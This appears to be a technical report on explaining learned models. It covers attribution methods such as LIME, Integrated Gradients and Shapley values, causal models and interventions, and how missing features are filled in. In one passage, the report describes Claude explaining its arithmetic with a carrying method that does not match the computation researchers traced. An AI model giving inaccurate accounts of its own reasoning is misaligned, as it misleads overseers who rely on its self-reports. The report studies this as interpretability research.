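# Feature attributions and causal models as explanations of what a learned model computes

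## What is being explained, and what an explanation is for

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to examples, unlike an ordinary program, which a person writes. Freiesleben (2022), in *What Does Explainable AI Explain?*, describes how supervised learning, in which the examples come with correct answers, usually works. People choose a broad family of candidate functions, a dataset, and a loss function that measures how far a prediction is from the correct answer. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, which can number in the billions, until the average loss over the dataset is small. The result is a learned function, a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs. For instance, a model of stroke risk might map a patient's age, blood pressure and body-mass index to a probability. Those three quantities are its input features. In an image model the input features are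 pixels, and in a language model they are words or pieces of words.

The people who train a model specify how it learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks. A model's developers can print out every parameter and still be unable to tell a patient why her predicted risk is high.

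Researchers try to close that gap in two main ways. Feature attribution divides one output among the input features and gives each a score. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients are the best-known methods. The other way is to build a causal model, either of how the inputs affect one another or of the steps inside the network. The theory of causal abstraction defines when a simple model of those steps matches the real ones. Some researchers doubt that controlling a model requires a full explanation.

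### Inside a network

A neural network computes in layers. The first layer turns the input, a list of numbers, into another list, and each later layer does the same to the list it receives. The numbers a layer produces are its activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write this as a₀ = x and aₖ = fₖ(aₖ₋₁), where x is the input, fₖ is the rule of layer k, and the activations of the last layer are the output. Activations change with the input, while parameters stay fixed once training ends. In the language models discussed most often in this report, each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another.

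A single activation rarely represents one recognisable thing, because networks spread information over many activations. Researchers therefore look for internal features, which are directions or subspaces in the space of activations. A direction specifies a weighted sum, such as 0.6 times one activation plus 0.8 times another. Joshi and colleagues define features purely geometrically, so experiments are needed to determine whether a given direction means anything to a person.

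Researchers often look for candidate directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained on the first network's activations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) applies one to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. An encoder takes a list of activations x and returns a much longer list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero. A decoder multiplies each coefficient zᵢ by a fixed direction dᵢ and adds the results, so that, up to a constant, x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the coefficients, and the second penalty pushes the encoder to use few directions at a time. For any one word in a text, a small number of active features from a very large pool then accounts for most of the layer's activations.

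A sparse autoencoder has far more directions than the layer has activations, so different sets of directions can reconstruct the same data about equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against treating the directions an autoencoder learns as "the" set of features that the network uses.

### One function, two networks

A very small function is enough to show why the inside of a model matters. Take three numbers a, b and c, and let

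y = (a + b) × c.

Network A computes (a + b) × c by forming the sum s = a + b and then multiplying s by c. Network B forms the products p = a × c and q = b × c and then adds them. For a = 2, b = 3 and c = 4, network A computes s = 5, network B computes p = 8 and q = 12, and both return 20. They agree on every other input too, because multiplication distributes over addition, so no collection of inputs and outputs, however large, can reveal which network produced it.

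*Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) calls networks functionally equivalent when they share an input-output function in this way. Some equivalences are trivial. For example, reordering the units within a layer changes the parameters but nothing important about the computation. Networks A and B differ by more than that, because B never computes a + b. Researchers also have to distinguish between such computations in trained models. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) studies a GPT model that adds three numbers and compares hypotheses about which two it adds first.

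Real networks can differ like this. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines ten training runs of the small language model Pythia-160m that differ only in their random seed. One test was to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, as in "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". All ten models were between 91 and 99% accurate. The paper then looks for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer on more than 90% of prompts. This set has exactly one head in two runs, two heads in four runs and three heads in three runs. In the remaining run, the smallest set found has five heads.

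Those ten models do not compute exactly the same function, since their accuracies differ a little, but He and colleagues built two networks that respond to inputs identically at a fixed delay. One is a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, and the other is a chain in which signals only move forward. Experiments that set the input and read the output at that delay give no evidence about which is which. Recording one interior unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

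### Causal models and interventions

To say precisely what differs between A and B one needs the idea of a causal model. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define a deterministic causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, together with one mechanism per variable, a rule that gives its value as a function of the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill:

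- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

With the gas connected, the knob at 3 (high), the igniter pressed and the meat on the grill, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by overriding that variable's rule and leaving every other rule unchanged. If somebody sets the flame to 1 by hand, the rule for the flame no longer applies and the meat comes out rare. The gas level stays at 3 because intervening on the flame can change its effects but not its causes.

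Networks A and B are causal models of the same sort. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) divides the variables of such a model into input, inner and output nodes. In A the only inner node is s, and in B the inner nodes are p and q. With the inputs kept at 2, 3 and 4, setting s to 10 in network A gives y = 40. Network B has no s, and setting p to 10 gives y = 10 + 12 = 22. The two networks give the same output for every input, but they respond differently to changes in their inner nodes.

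The same operation works on a large network. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked the company's model Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found that features for Texas were active as the model worked towards its answer, Austin. When they replaced those features with ones for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is good evidence that, at least for this question, the model used Texas as an intermediate step rather than simply recalling a memorised answer.

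In one sense, a neural network is already a causal model of itself. Every activation is a variable, every layer supplies the mechanisms, and a researcher with access to the parameters can intervene on any activation with perfect precision. Geiger and colleagues accept this but point out that such a model is useless to a human reader. They want a much smaller model, in terms a person can follow, that is still faithful to the network.

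Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind much of this mathematics, sorts questions about causes into three kinds, which he pictures as rungs of a ladder. Joshi and colleagues apply them to a language model that refuses some harmful requests:

- **Association.** Do certain activations go along with refusal? A yes means that one can read off from this layer whether the model will refuse. An earlier layer might still drive both the activations and the refusal.
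- **Intervention.** Does the refusal rate change when a researcher sets those activations to a chosen value? A yes establishes an effect on the prompts that the researcher tried, and leaves open whether the effect carries over to new kinds of prompt.
- **Counterfactual.** On one particular prompt the model complied with a harmful request. Would it have refused that same prompt if its activations had been different?

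Evidence from one rung generally isn't enough to answer a question on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues think that interpretability researchers often overlook this and describe correlations in words that imply a mechanism.

There is some disagreement about how hard the top rung is. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, notes that when a model is fixed, deterministic and easy to query, anyone can change an input, run it again and observe the counterfactual directly, which no doctor can do with a patient. Joshi and colleagues hold that counterfactual claims about a model's internals remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. The two positions seem compatible because they concern different variables. Rerunning the network shows what a given change of activations would have done on that prompt, but not whether the change altered only,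 say, the model's representation of harm. Most claims that people care about are of this second kind.

### The model and the world

Watson also asks what an explanation should be true to, a question that comes before any choice of method. He imagines that an accurate model diagnoses a patient, Jack, with a rare disease although Jack has no symptoms. If lowering only the heart rate in Jack's record removes the diagnosis, then heart rate is a cause of the model's output. But heart rate may not cause the disease itself, since it could be a proxy for an unmeasured mechanism in Jack's body. A person with Jack's other readings and a lower heart rate may not even be biologically possible.

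Watson recounts the case of a neural network that researchers trained to predict pneumonia patients' risk of death. It outperformed its competitors, and it rated patients with a history of asthma as low risk. Doctors knew that these patients were in danger and sent them quickly to intensive care, where the extra attention kept more of them alive. The model had learned a real pattern in its data, but a hospital that used it to decide who needs care would have ended the practice that produced the pattern.

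Freiesleben crosses the distinction between model and world with the one between association and intervention, which yields four different things to explain. For the pneumonia model they are:

| | Association | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| **The model** | How does predicted risk vary with asthma across patients? | How does predicted risk change if one alters only the asthma entry? |
| **The world** | How does the death rate vary with asthma across patients? | How would a patient's chance of survival change if a treatment cured the asthma? |

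Which cell matters depends on who is asking. If Jack suspects that the model penalised him for his race, he needs the truth about the model, even if the model matches biology badly. A patient who wants to lower her stroke risk needs to know what would protect her in the world. She may learn, correctly, that the model's prediction would have been favourable if her body-mass index had been 27 instead of 33, but this doesn't tell her whether losing weight would prevent a stroke. Advice that changes only the prediction would, in Freiesleben's phrase, teach her to "game the predictor". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a reference distribution, and that reading these as causal effects requires assumptions about the origin of the data that authors rarely state.

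### Four uses of an explanation

Even an explanation that is plainly about the model can serve different ends, and success at one does not guarantee success at another.

Understanding is the most familiar purpose of an explanation and the hardest to measure. Watson borrows a minimal standard from the philosopher James Woodward. An explanation must be at least approximately accurate, name conditions that bring the outcome about, and correctly describe some change to those conditions that would have produced a different outcome. This rules out explanations that only sound right. For example, Anthropic's researchers found that Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and one that works out its last digit. But when asked how it got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

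That answer describes the computation wrongly, but it would still work for predicting outputs on new inputs, because the schoolbook method gives the correct sum and the model usually does too. It would fail where the model makes mistakes, since errors in a rough estimate need not look like errors in carrying. A safety team also needs this kind of prediction. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists among the field's goals monitoring AI systems for signs of cognition related to dangerous behaviour, which is only worth doing if the signs remain reliable in untested situations.

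Predicting the effects of interventions requires knowing more than the formula a network computes. Somebody who knows that y = (a + b) × c can predict every output of networks A and B, but not what will happen when an inner variable changes. Researchers who test predictions about interventions often report either AUC or rank correlation. AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rank correlation compares two orderings of the same items, such as features ordered by their score and by their actual effect. It is 1 when the orders match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

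Control means producing an intended change in behaviour across the inputs that matter, without unwanted side effects. Sometimes this takes very little knowledge. For example, setting c to 0 makes the output 0 in both networks, so we don't need to know which one we have. Other changes depend on the network's internal structure. Suppose we want to remove the influence of b by fixing an inner variable and leaving the inputs alone. In network B, setting q to 0 makes the output a × c for all inputs. In network A, no fixed value of s works, because s combines a and b, so fixing it also removes the influence of a.

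## The case for attributing an output to input features

When a bank's model rejects a loan application, the applicant will probably want to know which entries on her form counted against her, and by how much. Supporters of feature attribution think that an explanation should provide this information as a score for each entry, and that computing the scores should require little or no access to the model's internals.

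In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) made an influential early case for attributing an output to input features. They wanted explanations short enough for a person to read and accurate about the model's behaviour near the given input. They also wanted a method that treats any model as a black box, so that people can compare a random forest with a neural network using the same kind of explanation.

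A year later, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, added the requirement that a method satisfy stated mathematical rules, or axioms, because they had found experimental tests of attribution methods hard to interpret. If deleting the highest-scoring pixels from an image lowers the model's confidence, the scores may be right, or the model may just be reacting to a damaged image unlike anything in its training data. Proving that a method satisfies sensible axioms at least excludes it as the source of some kinds of error.

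The methods from those years are still in use. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) describes Shapley values as the de facto standard for models that use tabular data.

### Gradients

The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one input changes. Take the function from the previous section, y = (a + b) × c, at a = 1, b = 2 and c = 3, where the output is 9. The slopes are

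- ∂y/∂a = c = 3
- ∂y/∂b = c = 3
- ∂y/∂c = a + b = 3

A tiny increase in any one input raises the output by about three times as much. These slopes are correct, but they don't show how much of the output of 9 came from each input. A common remedy is to multiply each slope by the input's value, which gives 3, 6 and 9, but these add up to 18, twice the output.

Gradients also fail where a function levels off. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e⁻⁵ˣ at x = 1. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 0.993, and x is the only input, so it must account for the whole rise. But the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so a gradient score makes x look almost irrelevant.

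### LIME

Ribeiro and his co-authors proposed LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, which fits a simple model around one input. It works as follows:

1. Break the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image. A mask z of ones and zeros records which parts are present.
2. Remove parts at random to make many variants, and run the model f on each.
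3. Give each variant a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
4. Fit a linear model g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … by minimising the sum of π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² over the variants, with a cap on how many parts may have nonzero weights. The weights w₁, w₂, … are the scores.

The toy function has three inputs and therefore only eight masks, so we can use them all. Let removing an input mean setting it to 0. The output is 9 with nothing removed, 3 without b, 6 without a, and 0 for the other five masks. If the weight π halves with every input removed, the best linear fit is

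g(z) = −4 + 2z_a + 4z_b + 6z_c

and the scores are 2, 4 and 6. The fit isn't exact even at the input we wanted to explain, where g gives 8 instead of 9. The scores also depend on σ. With equal weights on all masks they are 1.5, 3 and 4.5, and as the weights concentrate on the original input they approach 3, 6 and 9. Nothing in the procedure determines which σ is right.

In the first tests of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that used at most ten features for any one prediction, so they knew which features an explanation should identify. LIME recovered more than 90% of those features on average.

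### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and his co-authors introduced, replaces the slope at one point by an average slope along a path. The path starts at a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of whatever one wants to explain, and runs in a straight line to the actual input x. The score of input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

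Here α is the fraction of the path covered so far. For the toy function with baseline (0, 0, 0), the point at α is (α, 2α, 3α). All three slopes equal 3α there, since c = 3α and a + b = α + 2α. The average of 3α between α = 0 and α = 1 is 1.5, so the scores are

- a: 1 × 1.5 = 1.5
- b: 2 × 1.5 = 3
- c: 3 × 1.5 = 4.5

This time the attributions add up to 9 because, in each short step along the path, the output changes by the sum, over the inputs, of slope times distance moved. Adding up all the steps gives the whole difference between the output at x and the output at x′. For the same reason, the method gives x its full 0.993 in Sarpong and Commey's example.

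A computer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, and they advise developers to check the total and add points if it is inaccurate. The method needs gradients, so it doesn't work on models such as tree ensembles, whose output changes in jumps.

### Shapley values and SHAP

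Lloyd Shapley's 1953 formula from game theory divides a payoff among players who earned it jointly. To apply it to a model, we treat the inputs as players and choose a value function v(S), which gives the model's output when only the inputs in the set S are present. The simplest choice sets every absent input to its baseline value. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls the result Baseline Shapley.

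Now add the inputs one at a time, in some order, and write down how much each one raises the output when it arrives. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. For the toy function there are six:

| Order of arrival | a adds | b adds | c adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| a, c, b | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| b, a, c | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| b, c, a | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| c, a, b | 3 | 6 | 0 |
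| c, b, a | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| **Average** | **1.5** | **3** | **4.5** |

The usual formula groups together the orders in which the same set S of inputs arrives before input i. With d inputs in all,

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come first.

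Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agree on this function because it is a sum of two products, a × c and b × c. With a zero baseline, both methods split a product of different inputs equally among its factors.

Researchers had applied Shapley values to predictions before 2017, but the method became popular through SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They pointed out that LIME and several other methods all explain a prediction by a linear function of a mask, φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + …. They then found the weights for which LIME's regression yields exactly the Shapley values. For a mask with |z| of d inputs present, the weight is

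π(z) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |z|) × |z| × (d − |z|)]

where C(d, |z|) is the number of masks of that size. The weight is infinite for the full mask and the empty one, which forces the fit to be exact at both.

With three inputs, the six masks in between all have the same weight. In the toy example the fit must have φ₀ = 0 and scores that sum to 9. Given those constraints, the squared errors add up to

φ_a² + (3 − φ_a)² + φ_b² + (6 − φ_b)² + φ_c² + (9 − φ_c)²

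Each pair of terms is smallest when the score is half the number in the bracket, so the regression again returns 1.5, 3 and 4.5.

### The axioms

Completeness is the axiom that does most to give the scores a meaning. It requires that they add up to the output minus the baseline output:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

Game theorists call this property efficiency, and Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states that completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions", so the 4.5 for c is a share of the 9, in the same units. This is useful when the output is a quantity, such as an insurance premium. But it means that a method has to divide up effects that the inputs have only in combination. In the toy example, no input raises the output from 0 by itself, so every score is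 a share of a joint effect.

Linearity requires that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, f = αf₁ + βf₂, then its scores are the same weighted sum of the two models' scores. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) motivates this with ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models. If a forest's prediction is the average of its trees' predictions, we would naturally expect its scores to be the average of the trees' scores.

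The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for any input that never affects the output. Symmetry requires equal scores for two inputs that are interchangeable in the function and have equal values and equal baseline values.

Lastly, implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same input-output function get the same scores. Networks A and B from the previous section are such a pair, and both get 1.5, 3 and 4.5, since the calculations above used only the function. Sundararajan and colleagues regard this as a strength. Training may produce one network or the other because of something as trivial as the random starting point, and they don't want explanations to vary for that reason. But it also means the scores can't be used to find out whether a network computes a + b along the way, as A does.

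Some faster methods break this rule. Deep SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's approximation for neural networks, applies Shapley values layer by layer. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of the product x₁x₂x₃, where all three inputs are 1 and the baseline is 0. The layer-by-layer scores are ¼, ¼ and ½ if the network multiplies x₁ by x₂ first, but ½, ¼ and ¼ if it multiplies x₂ by x₃ first. The Shapley values for the whole function are ⅓ each.

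### What the uniqueness theorem guarantees

Much of the appeal of Shapley values comes from a uniqueness theorem. For any fixed value function v that is 0 when no inputs are present, Shapley's formula is the only way to assign scores that satisfies completeness, linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom.

The toy function shows why. Its value function adds 3 if a and c are both present and 6 if b and c are both present. Input b has no effect on the first part, so the dummy axiom gives it zero there. Inputs a and c are interchangeable in that part, so symmetry gives them equal scores, and completeness makes those scores 1.5 each. In the same way, the second part gives 3 each to b and c. Linearity then lets us add the two parts, so a, b and c get 1.5, 3 and 4.5, and the axioms allow no other scores. Every value function is a weighted sum of all-or-nothing parts like these, so the argument works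 in general.

The theorem needs all of its axioms. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, note that dropping symmetry, linearity or the dummy axiom allows other ways of dividing the total. For instance, always adding the inputs in the order a, b, c gives scores of 0, 0 and 9 and violates only symmetry.

Lundberg and Lee replaced the classical axioms with local accuracy, missingness (an absent input gets zero) and consistency, and wrongly claimed that this made symmetry redundant. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the input's score doesn't fall. Sundararajan and Najmi refuted the claim by showing that scoring inputs by a fixed order of arrival satisfies all three conditions but doesn't give the Shapley value.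 The same mistake affects an argument in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), which says that an older method for decision trees, Saabas values, must violate consistency because its scores differ from the Shapley values. That follows only if one also assumes symmetry, although the conclusion could still be true for other reasons.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem takes v as given. Someone has to decide what the model's output is when an input is "absent", and there are many ways to define it. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compare eight, including fixed baselines, random values and values drawn from real data, and none is best on every measure. The choice among marginal, conditional and causal versions, the subject of the next section, can determine whether a column that the model ignores gets a score of zero.

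When inputs can vary continuously, infinitely many methods satisfy the four classical axioms, including Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients, which can disagree. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), with baseline zero, the output is 216. Integrated Gradients divides it into 180 and 36, and Baseline Shapley into 170 and 46. For the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at (1, 3) with the same baseline, Integrated Gradients attributes the entire output of 1 to x₁, while Baseline Shapley attributes ½ to each input.

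Further axioms can single out either method. Of the two, only Integrated Gradients satisfies proportionality, which requires the scores to be proportional to the inputs' values when the function depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. Only Baseline Shapley satisfies demand monotonicity, which requires that if the function never decreases in some input, raising that input never lowers its score. Both requirements sound reasonable, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other in the min example seems "somewhat subjective". The division of the output is unique only after one has chosen a value function and a list of axioms.

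### Choosing a baseline

The baseline matters as much as the method. Suppose we explain the same output of 9 against the baseline (0, 0, 3) instead of (0, 0, 0). The baseline output is still 0, but c no longer changes between baseline and input. Both methods now give 3 to a, 6 to b and nothing to c. The scores now measure what a and b contribute when c is fixed at 3.

Attributing an output to input features can be useful. For example, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest explaining a loan refusal against a baseline that shares the applicant's age and anything else she can't change. The attribution then assigns the whole difference between her output and the baseline's to features she can change, such as whether she has a diploma.

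Often the aim is a neutral baseline, which is easier to find for some kinds of data than others. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an input with no signal and a near-zero output, such as a black image for a network that recognises objects. But any pixel that equals its baseline value gets a score of zero, so with a black baseline, the black fur of a black cat can never count as evidence for "cat".

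A neutral baseline is harder to choose for tabular data. A patient with an age and blood pressure of 0 is not neutral in any useful sense. A patient with average values in every column is more plausible but may resemble nobody in the data. Another option is to average the attribution scores over many baselines drawn from the data, which takes more computation.

Sarpong and Commey cite work in which switching Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline to a mean baseline changed the sign of most features' scores for the same model and input. They don't consider this a failure of the method, because choosing a different baseline means asking a different question. They instead fault researchers who don't report the baseline or who present the resulting scores as the only correct ones.

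### The cost of exact scores

Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every subset of the inputs. A set of d inputs has 2ᵈ subsets, which is about a million for 20 inputs and more than a billion for 30. If the value function averages over data, each subset takes many runs of the model.

Most software therefore estimates the values from a sample of subsets or orders. With randomly sampled orders, the typical error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes four times as many orders. For tree ensembles, however, the TreeSHAP algorithm uses the structure of the trees to compute exact values in a number of steps proportional to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D their depth. For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, this product is about 2.3 million, regardless of how many columns the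 table has.

Fraud detection needs scores within milliseconds, so Oliveira e Silva and colleagues train a second model to output the Shapley values in a single pass. Its values matched careful estimates from the regression method on the most important feature about 90% of the time with a zero baseline, 63% with conditional values, and 53% with counterfactual examples as baselines. The paper describes the approximation as highly faithful, which seems fair for the zero baseline but overstated for the other two.

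### Questions that attributions answer well

Attributions are most informative for linear models. If f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, then Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley both give input i the score wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), where x′ is the baseline. A reader who knows x and x′ can use the scores to recover the weight of every input that differs from its baseline value, and so predict how any change to those inputs would affect the output.

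Outside this class, very different functions can have the same scores. At (1, 2, 3), the linear function 1.5 × (a + b + c) has the same output as our toy function, 9, and the same scores, 1.5, 3 and 4.5. But setting c to 0 lowers the linear function to 4.5 and the toy function to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that their method did not address interactions between inputs or the logic of the network. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that, for sufficiently flexible models, complete and linear scores can be no better than guessing at some questions about changes to an input.

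A second good use is to audit which columns a model uses. By the dummy axiom, a nonzero score from Integrated Gradients or Baseline Shapley proves that a column affects the output for at least one input. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model of diabetes progression on ten columns, and the trained model used only three. Baseline Shapley gave the other seven scores of exactly zero. A zero score is weaker evidence that the model ignores a column, because a column it uses can score zero on a particular input, as c did above with the baseline (0, 0, 3). An auditor should therefore check many inputs and more than one baseline.

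Audits of this kind have caught real problems. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, nearly all of them in the atheism group. LIME doesn't strictly obey the dummy axiom, but the classifier's accuracy was only 57% on websites about the same two subjects, which confirmed that something was wrong.

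Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target. Several atoms in one molecule received identical attribution scores even though they were bonded to different neighbours. The researchers investigated and found a flaw in the network's design: it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

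Attributions can also screen a large number of inputs with relatively little computation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 positions, and removing them one at a time takes 10,000 runs of the model. Integrated Gradients scores all of them with 20 to 300 gradient computations, because each gradient covers every input at once. One can then change the few highest-scoring inputs and see how the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues favour direct tests of this kind over attribution scores when the question is precise enough to allow them, and a shortlist reduces the number of runs these tests need. The shortlist can still leave out an input that matters, so screening is safer for finding candidates than for ruling out the rest.

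## The case for using the causal relations among the inputs

The calculations in the previous section changed some inputs while holding the others fixed, which is always possible in a calculation but often impossible in life. Somebody who gets a raise will probably save more, so if a lender's model uses both salary and savings, the raise changes two of its inputs. Some researchers therefore want explanations to account for the causal relations among inputs. They think scores that ignore these relations mislead anyone who plans to act on the scores.

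### Three ways to leave a feature out

To compute the value function v(S) behind a Shapley value, we have to fill in the features that are absent from S. The worked examples so far set them to a fixed baseline, but one can also average over data. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, compare three options:

- Marginal values draw the absent features from the data without regard to the present ones, which breaks any dependence between the two groups: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].
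- Conditional values draw them only from cases that match the present features, which keeps every correlation, whatever its source: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].
- Causal values set the present features by intervention and let the effects flow to the absent ones: v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], where "do" marks the intervention.

All three agree if the features are independent. To see how far apart they can be, suppose that X₁ causes X₂, that X₂ always equals X₁, and that both have mean zero. We want to explain the output at the point (1, 1). One model outputs X₁ and another outputs X₂, so they make the same prediction for every case that can occur. With no features present v is 0, and with both present it is 1. The rest depends on the method:

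| Model reads | Method | v with only X₁ | v with only X₂ | Scores (X₁, X₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | Marginal | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| X₁ | Conditional | 1 | 1 | (½, ½) |
| X₁ | Causal | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| X₂ | Marginal | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| X₂ | Conditional | 1 | 1 | (½, ½) |
| X₂ | Causal | 1 | 1 | (½, ½) |

The causal rows differ because intervening on a variable changes its effects but not its causes. Setting X₁ to 1 makes X₂ equal 1 too, but setting X₂ to 1 leaves X₁ at its average of 0.

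Marginal scores show which column the model reads, which is what an auditor wants to know. Conditional scores measure how much information each column gives about the output. Because the two columns carry identical information, they get equal conditional scores whether the model reads X₁ or X₂. Causal scores measure how the output changes when somebody changes a feature in the world. Changing X₁ changes the output of either model, because X₁ affects X₂, but changing X₂ changes the output only if the model reads X₂.

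Even the causal scores do not predict the effect of changing a feature. When the model reads X₂, raising X₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1, not by ½. The scores have to add up to the output, so they split an effect that either feature could produce alone. To predict the effect of a change, one should look at v itself.

### The argument for breaking the dependence

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values but computed marginal ones as an approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the definition was wrong and should have used marginal values.

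Their argument distinguishes a feature of a person from the number that a computer feeds into the model. If we want to explain the algorithm, the relevant causes are the numbers. Anyone can type a different salary into the form, and the savings entry will stay the same, however salary and savings are related in real life. An intervention on some inputs therefore leaves the others with their usual joint distribution, so

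E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

which is the marginal value function. On this view marginal values are already causal, and computing them requires no knowledge of how the features affect one another outside the computer.

Janzing and colleagues also object that conditional values give credit to features that the model ignores, as happened to X₂ in the second row of the table. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, works this out for a linear model β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂, whose features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The conditional score of X₁ is

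φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

If the model ignores X₁, so that β₁ = 0, the score for X₁ is still ρβ₂x₁/2. Rozenfeld shows that for two features, the conditional scores are the average of two sets of scores, one that assumes X₁ causes X₂ and one that assumes the reverse. Each set gives the cause all the credit for the shared effect. He concludes that the conditional approach treats correlation as causation.

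### Impossible inputs and indirect effects

Breaking the dependence between inputs creates combinations that can't exist. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) points out that a marginal calculation on census data may combine the marital status "never married" with the relationship "husband". Kumar and colleagues describe a model whose input X₃ is always the product of X₁ and X₂. If we fix X₁ and X₂ and draw X₃ separately, almost every resulting input is impossible. The training data contained no such inputs, so the model's outputs on them may be close to arbitrary, but the scores depend on those outputs.

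A model's builder can exploit SHAP's use of artificial inputs. Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones, so that the explanation looks fair. Rozenfeld, who gives his own example of a driver's licence held by somebody under 16, considers such problems practical rather than theoretical. That seems right as a point about definitions, since marginal scores correctly describe the learned function, including its behaviour on impossible inputs. But the practical problem is still serious for an auditor, who cares about how the model treats real applicants.

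Conditional values avoid impossible inputs, but computing them exactly requires a separate conditional distribution for each subset of features. Adding a redundant column also changes the scores. In our example, a third column identical to the other two would reduce every conditional score from ½ to ⅓, although the predictions would be the same. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two approaches a "catch-22".

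In a different reply to Janzing, Heskes and colleagues accept that marginal values explain the algorithm, but they want to explain a prediction in terms of the world. Marginal values capture only direct effects, so a genetic marker that acts entirely through other features gets a score of zero. Conditional values don't solve this, because they are the same whether X₁ causes X₂, X₂ causes X₁, or something else causes both. Only causal values distinguish these cases. The dispute is therefore mostly about which question to ask, and someone who wants to act has good reason to ask the causal one.

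### Giving more credit to root causes

Frye and colleagues had proposed a different way to use causal knowledge. Their asymmetric Shapley values use the conditional value function but average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. This gives up the symmetry axiom and keeps the other three. In our example, X₁ always comes first and gets all the credit, so the scores are (1, 0) for both models.

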